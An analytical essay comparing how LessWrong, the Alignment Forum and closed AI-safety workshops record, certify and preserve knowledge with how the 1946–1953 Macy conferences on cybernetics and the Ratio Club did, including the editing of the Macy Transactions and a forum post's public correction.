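# LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and closed workshops as keepers of knowledge, compared with the Macy conferences on cybernetics

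## The Macy conferences, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and how to compare them

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses the measurement to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists developed the subject in the United States in the 1940s. Much of their discussion took place at the Macy conferences, ten invitation-only meetings that the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a medical research charity, funded between 1946 and 1953.

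AI safety is a younger field whose researchers study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of them work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the field's early work appeared on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or came out of invitation-only meetings, and journals played a small part.

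A knowledge infrastructure is the people, venues, rules and records through which a community produces, checks, stores and passes on what it knows. Established disciplines already have most of this, in the form of journals, referees, libraries and degree courses. The cyberneticians and the AI safety researchers each had to build their own. The question in comparing them is whether the newer arrangement does the work of a scientific institution better than the older one did.

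### The Macy conferences

The series grew out of a meeting in May 1942. Frank Fremont-Smith, the Macy Foundation's medical director, and Lawrence K. Frank, a social scientist, invited about twenty researchers to discuss hypnosis and the conditioned reflex. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth spoke there about purposive behaviour, in which an organism or a machine steers towards a goal by correcting its errors. Several of those who heard him became the core of a larger group, which first met on 8 and 9 March 1946 at the Beekman Hotel in New York.

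Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, chaired that meeting and the nine that followed. *The Macy Conferences*, a chronology that the American Society for Cybernetics compiled from historians' books, lists twenty-one core members and one guest at the first meeting. Core members attended regularly, while guests came to one meeting or a few. The regulars included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann and Walter Pitts. The society's list of members by discipline also includes the electrical engineer Julian Bigelow, the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. Many of the regulars were psychologists, but only one, F. S. C. Northrop, was a philosopher. The others showed little interest in his questions, and he rarely spoke after the first meeting. Including later guests, such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory,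 the rosters list about seventy people.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who wrote a history of the group, divided its discussions into units, each a presentation and the debate that followed. By his count, which the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces, seventeen units dealt with a logic machine as a model of both the brain and the computer. Eleven dealt with human and social communication, seven with analogies between organisms and machines, and another seven with neurosis and mental illness. At most five dealt with robots, which later came to represent cybernetics to the public.

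The Macy conferences were not called conferences on cybernetics until the seventh meeting. The first meeting was titled "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the organisers changed the wording twice in the next two years. At the sixth meeting, in 1949, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer, found the current title daunting and proposed "cybernetics", which Wiener had just used as the title of a book.

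Being invited to a meeting did not guarantee a place in the core group. Erik Erikson gave a talk on child psychiatry in March 1947, and Bateson and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson wanted to make him a regular. Others found the talk too loose and blocked him, and Erikson disliked the group's attention to machines. The geneticist Max Delbrück came in 1948 as a likely member, at von Neumann's urging, and did not return. In the 1960s he called the discussion "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane", though his opinion may have grown harsher by then. Some regulars also left, including the psychologist Molly Harrower, who resigned before the sixth meeting. She had already threatened to do so over the group's rough reception of the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. Wiener and von Neumann, now the people most often associated with the conferences, attended none of the last three. When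 McCulloch opened the ninth, in 1952, he complained of clashing schedules and of military secrecy, which kept von Neumann and the psychologist Alex Bavelas from presenting some of their current work.

### Fremont-Smith's format

The cybernetics series was one of many that the Macy Foundation ran. Between 1941 and 1960 the foundation held about 160 conferences, on subjects from blood clotting and liver injury to infancy and ageing, and Fremont-Smith gave them all the same format. He had come to the foundation in 1936 and concluded that medicine suffered because its specialists did not talk to one another. Ordinary conferences, where people read finished papers and then took a few questions, did little to change that.

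His remedy was a small group that met repeatedly. At most twenty-five people, including about five guests, met for two days at a time. Each day one or two of them presented work, usually unfinished, and the others could interrupt freely. Fremont-Smith valued free discussion above authoritative statements, and much later, in 1969, he published a neurological argument in favour of interruption. Meeting repeatedly mattered as much as interrupting. Several participants recalled that they could hardly follow one another at first and developed a common language only over successive meetings. Fremont-Smith told the first cybernetics meeting that "Each group, when it comes together, is an experiment" and that the foundation would plan further meetings if the members wanted them.

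In practice the cybernetics group strained the format from the beginning. At least ten people gave presentations at the first meeting, which lasted two days. The third meeting had more than the planned five guests, and the ninth had nine. Free interruption also let discussions drift toward whatever interested the most vocal participants. In 1950 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, later an important figure in computing, spoke about what makes speech intelligible over a noisy channel, and the discussion moved on to emotional tone and then to the speech of parrots. A year later Bavelas described experiments on communication in small groups, and his listeners took up game theory, extrasensory perception and anxiety about automatic machines. Readers who think new fields start from such exchanges will think the format worked, though Delbrück plainly disagreed.

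What outsiders could learn of all this depended on the Transactions, five edited volumes that cover the sixth to the tenth meetings.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about forming accurate beliefs in spite of overconfidence and wishful thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, began publishing there in 2006 alongside the economist Robin Hanson and others. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong, a new community site, in 2009 and seeded it with the Sequences, series of daily essays that drew many readers and writers. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared the site dead. In 2017 a team under Oliver Habryka took over from the volunteers who had run the site in their spare time, rebuilt the software and gave the site its first full-time developers.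 The team is now a nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, funded mainly by donations from private individuals.

The same team built the Alignment Forum. Technical researchers had used a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, since about 2015. Pablo (2022), an editor of the wiki on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the announcement of a beta version of its replacement to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. On the day of the launch, Habryka (2018) wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that a core goal was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical alignment research. Lightcone later wrote that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to work into the field from public material, if it was possible at all, because so much of the field's knowledge was passed on in conversations with a few researchers.

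LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a codebase and a database but differ in who may write. A post on the Alignment Forum can also be read on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can join the discussion. The Alignment Forum shows only a selected part of that discussion.

Anyone may register on LessWrong and submit a post. Moderators review newcomers' submissions and reject some, for example when they think a post makes reasoning mistakes that the Sequences already cover. During 2025 the volume of new material they had to handle more than tripled, and much of the increase was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. In 2026 the team set out a stricter policy in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*. If a language model wrote a passage or rewrote several sentences in a row, the author must put that text in a labelled block. Light line edits and lightly corrected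 transcripts of the author's own dictation need no label. The moderators' main reason is that readers should be able to take a post as testimony, a person's own account of what they think and have noticed. In the comments on the announcement, some established users objected that careful writing done with an AI's help does not divide into separate human and machine blocks.

The Alignment Forum is far more selective. Its team explained the rules in an August 2021 FAQ titled *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Between 50 and 100 members could post and comment without review, and each could also promote other people's writing to the site. Membership usually required several existing members to be excited about a person's work, and a professional job in alignment was not enough. Non-members could post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promoted the piece, or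 they could submit it to the Alignment Forum and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision. An author whose post was accepted that way could then join the discussion of it. A board with representatives of the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a LessWrong post, complains about how the forum admits members. An administrator replied in the comments that the team accepts almost no applications directly, but considers them when it chooses new members in occasional rounds of invitations. As at the Macy conferences, insiders admit newcomers whose work they already know and like. But Erikson had nowhere else to keep talking to the Macy core group after it turned him down, whereas a researcher without Alignment Forum membership can post straight away on LessWrong, where many of the members will see it.

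LessWrong is large and still growing. *Voting results for the 2024 Review*, published in February 2026, reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and that 363 people voted in the review, a yearly reassessment of older posts. In 2025 the site had about 4.2 million visitors, almost twice as many as in earlier years, and 22 million page views. But a small number of people can shift the count of posts. In November 2025 Lightcone ran Inkhaven, a residency whose participants had to publish every day. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* reports that monthly posts rose from 477 to 749 and monthly words from 1.0 to 1.46 million, and attributes the rise to 21 participants and three imitators. Many of these posts have nothing to do with AI. The Alignment Forum, which admits few posts on other subjects, had gathered about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments from several hundred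 researchers by August 2021.

AI safety also has closed workshops, which are research meetings that people attend by invitation or selection, and whose results may or may not be published. In form, they are the closest present-day equivalent of the Macy conferences. Some take place at Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, that Lightcone runs and rents out. Outside organisations run nearly all the events there, a few of which are private.

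### Four functions and six tasks

People who study scientific publishing usually credit it with four functions, which are clearest in a journal. Training is not among them, because in an established science university departments train new researchers. A community without departments has to train its own researchers to carry on the work and train others in turn, so this comparison includes training as a fifth function.

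| Function | How an established science performs it | Task for a new field |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A journal prints the author's name and the date of receipt, which settles who found what first | Recording discussion |
| Awareness | Journals and indexes bring new work to the people who could use it | Building on earlier results; reaching mainstream science |
| Certification | Referees read a paper before it appears, and editors reject what fails | Deciding what to trust |
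| Archiving | Libraries keep copies for as long as anyone may want them | Preserving the record |
| Training | Departments teach courses and supervise doctorates | Training successors |

Registration here means recording discussion, because both communities did much of their thinking in conversation. Journals receive results that somebody has already written down. In a Macy meeting or an alignment workshop, an idea may arise in an exchange among four people, and unless somebody records it, later readers have nothing with a name and date to cite.

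Awareness covers two tasks. Members of a community need to find what their colleagues did five years ago to build on it, and scientists elsewhere need to hear of the work at all. A group might do well at the first and badly at the second if it has a dense internal literature that nobody outside cites. The reverse might happen if a field's slogans become widely known while its own members keep reopening the same argument.

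In a community of this kind, certification means any procedure, with or without referees, that helps readers judge how far to trust a claim they cannot check. On the two forums, users' weighted votes, which add up to a score called karma, provide part of this certification. In a meeting of twenty-five people, the only evidence may be who objected and whether the speaker had an answer.

We can fairly judge the Alignment Forum against this list because its founders claimed that the site would do most of what is on it. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* argued that journals and conferences may have been the best tools in the past, but that a well-designed forum now offers immediate publication, easy sharing and a distributed rating of quality, which it likened to peer review. The team hoped that the site would serve as "the archive and library of the field", and counted the introduction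 of new researchers among its main benefits. They welcomed anything that a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, a standard that Fremont-Smith might also have set. The Macy Foundation had narrower ambitions for its printed volumes. It wanted to document the talk and let a wider audience follow experts as they exchanged ideas.

### Limits of the comparison

The Macy conferences ended some seventy years ago, while the forums are still running. Hindsight shows which of the ideas and people at the Beekman Hotel mattered later, but it also distorts. Ross Ashby, who became one of the best-known cyberneticians, came to only one meeting, and the American Society for Cybernetics judges that later accounts have exaggerated the roles of Wiener and especially von Neumann. The evidence is also thin in places, since the first five meetings left no published proceedings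 and Steve Heims, decades later, was the first historian to study the conferences as a subject in their own right. LessWrong, at seventeen, is much easier to observe because nearly everything on it is public and much of it can be counted, but nobody can yet say which of its posts will matter in 2090. Age matters more for some of the six tasks than for others. The Alignment Forum has already outlasted the seven-year Macy series, which is long enough to show how it records and rates its members' work, but we can still only forecast whether it can preserve that work for seventy years.

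The difference in scale also complicates the comparison. The ten Macy meetings took twenty-one days in total. A complete reprint of the Transactions fills 734 pages, or about 330,000 words at 450 words a page, and LessWrong users published more than four times that in November 2025 alone. Raw totals will therefore favour the website on almost any measure of output. Proportions are more informative, such as the share of the talk that left a usable record or the share of posts that anyone went back to check. It also helps to compare groups of similar size. The Alignment Forum of 2021, with its 50 to 100 members, was close in size to the seventy or so people who ever attended a Macy meeting, and about as hard to enter. LessWrong as a whole, with its millions of visitors, has no counterpart from the Macy era, except perhaps the public that read about cybernetics in *Time*.

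The two sets of organisers also had different aims. The Alignment Forum's team set out to help a young field develop "good standards and methodologies". The Macy organisers' aims are harder to establish. Fremont-Smith cared about communication between the sciences, and in 1949 he was still appealing to the group for a collaboration between physics and psychology that might help to unify them. Some scholars think the real purpose was to carry the new ideas to social scientists. The separate session that Bateson arranged for them in September 1946, at the suggestion of the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, offers some support for this view. *The 'Macy Conferences'*, an essay from the American Society for Cybernetics, questions whether what emerged was ever the coherent and discrete field that its later champions and critics had in mind, though the society presents this as one person's opinion. McCulloch's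 own summary lends the doubt some weight. When the group asked him in 1953 what it had agreed on in ten meetings, the most notable thing he could report was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

This matters most for the training of successors. Nearly everyone in the core group of the Macy conferences already had a discipline to return to, with its own students and journals. The conferences could leave a good deal undone because people in neurophysiology, mathematics and anthropology were doing that work elsewhere. For that reason, the fact that cybernetics did not last as a university subject should not simply be counted as the conferences' failure. Many people in AI safety have had no other discipline to return to, so a gap in the forums' work is more likely to remain unfilled.

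## Turning conversation into a record

The Macy group was slow to start recording its discussions, the first of the six tasks. It met five times before appointing anyone to edit its proceedings, and by then most of what people had said was lost.

### From shorthand to print

Early attempts to record and transcribe the talk were crude, and according to the American Society for Cybernetics only fragments of the results survive. Margaret Mead also took notes, but in a private shorthand that nobody else can read. After the third meeting, in March 1947, McCulloch tried to fill the gaps by summarizing the key points of all three meetings and sending the summary to the people who had attended. It is still the main source for those meetings, though it takes up only ten pages, or about three per meeting, in a 2004 collection of essays and documents on the conferences.

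At its sixth meeting, in 1949, the group asked Heinz von Foerster to edit its Transactions. He had just given his first talk there, and the group allegedly chose him so that he could practise his English. Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber became his assistants. The three kept the job for the rest of the series, and their five volumes came out between 1950 and 1955.

The media historian Claus Pias (2004) reconstructs how they worked in *Zeit der Kybernetik*, his introduction to that collection. A stenographer recorded the discussion, and the editors had to turn the notes into fluent dialogue. Von Foerster wrote that this meant arranging, smoothing, clarifying and condensing what people had said. He wanted to keep first names and some of the jokes and sharp remarks, which he called "those delightful enzymes" because they helped a sluggish discussion along. Some of the spontaneity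 in the printed text is therefore the editors' work.

The speakers could change the text themselves. In January 1953 McCulloch wrote to J. A. Winter, one of several people whose requests to attend he turned down. He explained that the members fought in their shirt sleeves, and that nothing went to print until every man had gone over his own remarks and had a chance to "delete the more objectionable phrases". The benefit of this rule is that people will try out a half-formed idea in front of strangers from other disciplines if they know they can withdraw it later. But a reader of the Transactions cannot tell whether a speaker was careful at the time or only became so when he read the proofs.

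In September 1949 John Stroud, a psychologist who had spoken at the sixth meeting, urged the editors to use tape recorders and offered to bring his own if necessary. Pias thinks the move from shorthand to sound recording made the group notice how much a written text leaves out. Von Foerster listed such missing details as "the tone of the voice, the gesture, the smiles", and the way a speaker turned towards one listener or another. The group also documented who sat where.

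The editors probably kept well over half of what people said, far more than ordinary minutes preserve. The four volumes that include discussion average about 74,000 words each, at 450 words a page. If the group talked for six hours on each of two days, at 150 words a minute, it produced about 108,000 words. This comparison is rough, because the hours are a guess and some of the printed pages are references and appendices.

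### Janet Freed's written drafts

Much of the labour fell to Janet Freed, Fremont-Smith's secretary and the conferences' administrative assistant. According to VICE, which draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, the rooms were noisy and she had to guess at the spelling of technical terms from half a dozen disciplines. Many speakers rambled, and most gave her no notes or drafts to work from. At an editorial meeting she insisted that speakers hand in a written draft before the conference, and they began to do so.

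Her rule gave the editors correct names and a reliable text of each presentation, but it didn't help them record the interruptions, which were the reason Fremont-Smith had given up ordinary conferences. Anyone who transcribes a discussion among specialists still has this problem, because the speaker can easily supply the formal talk, but the record of the exchange that follows depends on whoever takes it down.

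Histories of the conferences seldom mention Freed. Some accounts spell her name Freud, and according to VICE, there is too little evidence to settle which spelling is right. The American Philosophical Society, which keeps McCulloch's papers, lists "Freed, Janet" in its catalogue among the subjects of a 68-page file from 1949 and 1950, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #8*. The archive assigned the number, which does not refer to the eighth conference.

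### What the editors took out

Von Foerster drafted a preface that described all this openly for the volume on the eighth meeting, held in 1951. Teuber and Mead rewrote almost all of it. When Teuber returned it in February 1952, he asked von Foerster whether he still recognised his child. The result seems to be Mead, Teuber and von Foerster's *A Note by the Editors (1951)*, which fills eight pages of the modern reprint. The volume on the ninth meeting opens with an editors' note of the same length.

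Pias found von Foerster's draft in the archives. In one deleted passage, von Foerster wrote that after six years the group had developed no jargon or language of its own. Its members instead shared a set of conceptual models and an ethos in which tones of voice carried a common meaning. Other participants recalled that a common language had emerged over the years. If von Foerster was right, the printed Transactions leave out the tones of voice that allowed the members to understand one another.

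Contemporary reviewers had trouble with the books. In the reviews Pias collected, many of them from medicine, most reviewers resorted to calling the volumes stimulating. Several said that nobody could summarise such a work and listed the contributions instead, while others complained of loose reasoning. A full record of a discussion is a good source for a historian but hard reading for a working scientist who wants to know what the group concluded.

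The transcripts are also a poor guide to who agreed with whom. McCulloch, who had to list the group's points of agreement in 1953, remarked that those who agreed left "nary a trace" in the record. Unlike people who object, people who are persuaded usually say nothing, so a historian who counts speeches will find more conflict than there was and give too much weight to the members who talked most.

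In *For God's Sake, Margaret* (Brand, 1976), a joint interview with Mead and Bateson about the conferences, Mead gave another reason why some people were silent. She recalled that McCulloch invited people and then kept them from talking, because he had a plan for what the group should discuss over several years. She said he told the physiologist Ralph Gerard, "You can talk next year." Bateson agreed that there had been a plan, but thought McCulloch was an awfully good chairman. These memories were almost thirty years old, and Gerard did speak at the first meeting, at least to comment that the brain is more analogue than digital. But a transcript of speeches would not show a chairman refusing to give someone the floor.

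In the same interview, Mead and Bateson argued about what a record is for. They were discussing anthropological film, but the argument applies equally to transcripts. Mead wanted a camera on a tripod, running for as long as possible, so that other people could later find things the person filming had missed. She said other researchers had done this for twenty-five years with the films she and Bateson made in Bali. Bateson replied that a camera catches one percent of what happens in any case, and that he would rather choose the one percent that showed something. Mead answered that nobody could then analyze the material further.

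Mead has the stronger argument when the aim is a scientific record, because a later reader may have questions that the editor never thought of. Yet the Transactions, which she helped to edit, are closer to Bateson's idea, since the editors chose and shaped the material to give readers the sense of a lively exchange. Brand's own text is also an incomplete record. Mead had to warn Bateson, who was sketching a diagram, that the tape would not pick it up, and the printed interview has a gap where somebody changed the cassette.

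### Six meetings without a printed discussion

The 2016 reprint, which Pias edited, reproduces only the volumes on the sixth to tenth meetings, according to the library catalogue of the College of the Holy Cross. The book's back cover wrongly says that it contains "the complete transcripts of all ten Macy Conferences". The cataloguer also corrected the subtitle, which gives the dates as 1946 to 1953, to "Macy Conferences 1949-1953".

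The record is incomplete even for those five meetings. The editors left out the discussion from the tenth meeting because they judged that it would not read well. The omission is visible in the page numbers for each meeting in the contents list of Pias's earlier edition.

| Meeting | Titled sessions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth, 1949 | 5 | 138 |
| Seventh, 1950 | 7 | 172 |
| Eighth, 1951 | 6 | 192 |
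| Ninth, 1952 | 10 | 152 |
| Tenth, 1953 | 3 | 47 |

Licklider's session on distorted speech, including the digression about parrots, fills 45 pages, while the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter's paper at the tenth and last meeting fills eight. The surviving record of that meeting is mostly prepared text, which Freed's rule had made easy to print. So the published record includes the discussion from four of the ten meetings.

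The American Society for Cybernetics reports that, by all accounts, the first five meetings were the liveliest. They included Köhler's clash with Pitts and McCulloch, the talk that lost Erikson his place, and the discussion that Delbrück called inane. Nobody can now check whether Delbrück was fair. McCulloch's papers help a little. They include a 27-page file, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #1* (1946), and a 77-page file, *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #5* (1947), which names Delbrück and the linguist Roman Jakobson, both guests at the fifth meeting. Together, the files are shorter than any of the four volumes with discussion.

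Where there is no record, people rely on memory, and their memories disagree. Bateson told Brand that at the 1942 meeting, from which the series grew, most of the talk about feedback took place over lunch. Mead said she knew he always told people that, but "I didn't sit at the same place at lunch", and she had heard the subject come up in the meeting itself. She could not remember one early participant's name, but said "the lists survive all right". Bateson named Wiener, Rosenblueth, McCulloch and Bigelow as candidates and asked who had really put the central ideas together, but neither he nor Mead knew.

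Mead would not have minded such uncertainty much, since she told Brand that physical scientists' quarrels over priority bored her. But the uncertainty went beyond who deserved credit. An essay from the American Society for Cybernetics argues that accounts of the origins of cybernetics came to rely on anecdote because documents were lacking and the published volumes were obscure. Both admirers and critics told simplified stories, such as the claim that the ten conferences created the field. According to the essay, most of the field's basic agenda already existed in 1942.

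The volumes that did come out have proved useful. Steve Heims (1991), a physicist who had attended none of the meetings, says in *The Cybernetics Group* that he began his history after coming across the published proceedings during the Vietnam War. He first planned to assess each participant's contribution to a discipline, but that did not work. The project succeeded only when he made the conversations themselves his subject, which he could do because they had been printed. He had also contacted as many participants as he could, but by 1991 most were dead.

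### How a forum thread records itself

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the participants write the conversation themselves, so nobody has to transcribe it. The software adds a name and a time to every comment and attaches each reply to the comment it answers, even if the reply arrives months later. Ten people can answer the same paragraph, and a reader can follow each line of argument separately. In a room, people have to speak one at a time, so a good objection may have to wait until the subject has changed.

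The forums also record silent agreement better than the Transactions did. LessWrong readers can vote on whether a comment was worth making and, separately, on whether they agree with it, so someone who would never write "I think so too" can express the same thing in a second. Readers can see how many votes a comment received and which way they went, but not who voted or why, and some users' votes count for more than others'. A reader who did not vote may have agreed, disagreed or stopped reading.

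However, the Alignment Forum shows only part of the discussion, so a newcomer's objection may appear on LessWrong but not in the Alignment Forum's version of the page. Anyone who wants the whole record of a post has to know to read it on LessWrong.

The forums have also published something close to a Macy volume. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, began posting logs of private online chats between alignment researchers, starting with *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. The editors explained that they had corrected typing errors and a few confusing sentences, and had reordered some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, adding timestamps where they did so. Von Foerster and his colleagues had the same reasons for rearranging, but readers of the Transactions have to trust them about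 the order of the speeches.

LessWrong now requires authors to label passages that a language model has rewritten. If the rule also covered rewriting by human editors, long stretches of the Macy Transactions would probably need a label.

A thread's greatest weakness is that it contains only what somebody chose to write. By 2017 LessWrong had eight years of posts and comments online, but according to Lightcone, much of what a newcomer to alignment research needed to know still passed from person to person in conversation.

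### Two corrections

The sixth Macy meeting opened with a message from von Neumann, who was absent. He had estimated the number of neurons in the brain and the number of connections between them, and had concluded that there were too few to account for what people can do. He inferred that the brain must also use something else, perhaps the chemistry inside each neuron. The physiologists liked this idea, but McCulloch did not, because the message cast doubt on the model that he and Pitts had developed, in which networks of simple neurons carry out logical operations. McCulloch defended the model, and then Pitts ended the debate by showing that von Neumann's calculation was invalid.

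The introductory discussion takes up twelve pages of the reprint. Later readers can see from it that von Neumann, one of the century's leading mathematicians, made a mistake about the brain and that Pitts, a much younger colleague, caught it. The same exchange at one of the first five meetings would at best have become a line in a summary by McCulloch, who had a stake in the outcome. Even the printed version lacks a reply from von Neumann, who was not there. And because speakers could revise their remarks, nobody can be sure that Pitts's argument was as clear that morning as it is in print.

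The forum's counterpart is a well-known post from November 2022 by a researcher who writes as janus, first titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce the kind of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. The post described how one of OpenAI's models kept giving the same few answers, even when asked for a random number, and named RLHF as the cause. Janus then learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model, so janus shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, put a prominent correction at the top and left the original text below it.

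This is a better record of a mistake than the Macy volume. Readers can see the original claim and the correction on one page, and the dates on the comments show which were written before the correction. The correction is less informative about how janus found out. It credits several credible sources without naming them, so later readers cannot identify the people who supplied at least part of the decisive evidence.

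In the correction, janus also explains why the mistake lasted so long. For months janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected. janus admits to having perhaps taken the lack of contradiction from people who seemed to be in the know as confirmation. McCulloch had noticed that agreement leaves no trace in a transcript. janus had the opposite problem, because people who had not agreed, and may simply not have known, seemed to have agreed. A disagreement vote might have helped if one of those conversations had taken place on the forum.

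### Signs of an adequate record

A record should let someone who was not there tell who raised an objection, what it was aimed at and whether anyone answered. Forum threads usually do this, and so do four of the five Macy volumes. The volume on the tenth meeting does not, because it includes what three speakers had prepared but not how the others responded.

Readers should also be able to see what changed between the conversation and the published text, which matters more than how much changed. The editors of the 2021 chat logs moved messages around but marked the places, so a sceptical reader can allow for it. The Macy members' deletions were unmarked, and only a letter to a rejected applicant shows how freely the members could make them. If nobody says anything foolish in a long published discussion, that may be a sign that remarks were removed.

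An incomplete record is nearly as useful as a complete one if readers know what is missing. No one could mistake McCulloch's ten pages for a transcript, so they mislead nobody. The back cover of the 2016 reprint does more harm than a gap would, because a student who believes it will conclude that the participants said nothing worth printing before 1949. A forum reader would make a similar mistake by treating a thread as the whole of a debate between people who also share an office.

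When nobody challenges a claim, a good record distinguishes people who agreed from people who were absent, had no opinion or never got to speak. The Macy volumes list who attended, and agreement votes on LessWrong provide more information, but neither is enough to show that the people best placed to know supported the claim.

The most demanding test of a record is to have an intelligent outsider use it to summarize where the argument stood at the end, then show the summary to the participants. Forum users could do this now with any thread they consider important, while its writers are still around to say what the outsider got wrong.

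## What closed workshops let out of the room

Nobody can run that test on a meeting that left no record, and most closed meetings leave far less than the later Macy conferences did. Organisers often limit the record deliberately, because people are readier to try out a half-formed idea or attack a colleague's work when strangers won't read about it afterwards. But some of those strangers could have used the idea or spotted its flaws. Organisers settle this conflict in several ways.

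| What gets out | Gain in candour | Cost in later use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Speakers risk only the opinion of the people present | Newcomers and historians depend on memories, letters and private notes |
| Content without names | Speakers can depart from their employer's line | Readers cannot credit the source, question it or judge its expertise |
| A summary | Individual remarks stay private | The writer decides what mattered, and objections tend to drop out |
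| Recorded talks | The discussion afterwards can stay private | Viewers get prepared positions without the replies |
| Full proceedings | Little, unless speakers may revise their remarks | Readers lose least, but the text takes long to edit and to read |

Closed workshops that share content without names usually do so under the Chatham House Rule. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, adopted the rule in 1927, according to *Chatham House Rule*, a guide by the American think tank RFF for its own events. Participants "are free to use the information received", including by publishing it, but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else took part. Chatham House disciplines members who break the rule, though it uses the rule at only a small proportion of its own meetings.

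The rule suits diplomats better than scientists, because to judge how far to trust a technical claim, a reader needs to know whether the speaker ran the experiment or only heard about it. Readers of janus's correction have the same difficulty, since its sources are unnamed.

### The Ratio Club

In July 1949, the same year the Macy group appointed its editor, the neurologist John Bates proposed a dining club for talking about cybernetics. Bates, who worked at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, wanted a simple meal, a blackboard and about fifteen people who had Wiener's ideas before his book came out. Professors could not join, because Bates thought they would inhibit the others, and members who became professors were expected to resign. The club was named the Ratio Club and grew to 21 members, most of them young brain scientists. Ross Ashby and Grey Walter belonged from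 the start. Alan Turing joined after the first meeting, where the zoologist John Pringle had asked for a mathematician to keep the biologists in order.

The Ratio Club published no proceedings. Most of what we know about it comes from Phil Husbands and Owen Holland (2008), who pieced its history together half a century later in *The Ratio Club*. They list 38 meetings between September 1949 and November 1958, including one that was cancelled at the last minute. Meeting notices in Bates's papers, surviving members' records and a list that Bates drew up in the mid-1980s disagreed, so Husbands and Holland checked them against letters and notes. They could do this because Bates, as secretary, had kept many of the club's records, according to the Archives Hub catalogue. The Wellcome Collection in London now holds these papers.

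The list gives speakers and titles. For the content of the early talks, the historians Husbands and Holland relied on a notebook that the engineer John Westcott kept from 1949 to 1953. Records of what people said in reply survive only by luck. In 1950, for instance, Ashby discussed with Pringle and the physicist Thomas Gold how much information an animal's genes must contain. Gold objected that a single bit could produce the most complicated organisation once the machinery to produce it existed. Husbands and Holland think this demolished Ashby's argument, and they know about it because Ashby wrote it down in his private journal. Turing's talk on educating a digital computer, in December 1950, set off such a lively discussion that the statistician Jack Good wrote to Bates to apologise for being too vociferous, but the letter doesn't show what he had objected to.

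Other records of the Ratio Club were lost or never made. Members taped a session on the origin of life at Cambridge in May 1952, but the recording has not been found. In 1951 they considered writing a book together, like Wiener's *Cybernetics* "but somewhat tidier", but never did. Thirty years later Pringle found an old photograph and urged Bates to help write the club's history, but that project stalled too. When Husbands and Holland interviewed the surviving members, half pronounced the club's name like the ratio of two numbers and the other half insisted on the Latin "rat-ee-oh".

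Husbands and Holland argue that, without proceedings, the club could influence science only through its members' effect on one another and on their own later work. They contrast this with the Macy volumes, which they describe as lightly edited verbatim transcripts, although von Foerster and his colleagues edited them much more heavily than that. The club's influence through its members was still considerable. Horace Barlow, a doctoral student when the club began, became a leading neuroscientist and traced much of his career to its evening meetings. Club members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers from a London symposium that appeared in the first issue of a new journal on information theory in February 1953. Ashby and the psychologist William Hick took their disagreement over whether random processes can be a source of information from the club to *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*,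 where anyone could follow it.

Members valued the privacy, though publication was not their main worry. How freely people talk also depends on who is in the room. In 1952 Ashby proposed admitting J. Z. Young, a professor of anatomy. Donald Sholl, who worked in Young's department, objected in a protest to Bates, saying the club was useful because nobody had to be on guard in an argument. Young already came to some meetings as a guest, but Sholl feared having his head of department as a fellow member, and a rule about quotation would not have removed that fear.

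### From a workshop to a paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the 2021 chat logs, held small workshops that resembled the Ratio Club's meetings but lasted longer. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 25 workshops between April 2013 and July 2018, all but one in Berkeley. Most brought together eight to thirteen people for between two days and three weeks. Some were for people who had attended earlier ones, and others introduced researchers from different backgrounds to MIRI's open problems.

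One result from the April 2013 workshop shows how work got out. It concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes computer programs that play the game once, after reading each other's source code. A program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but this method fails if even one line of the code differs. The paper's programs instead cooperate on the basis of a proof.

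Suppose that each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make S true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S, and both programs cooperate. Neither can be exploited, because neither cooperates without proof that the other will.

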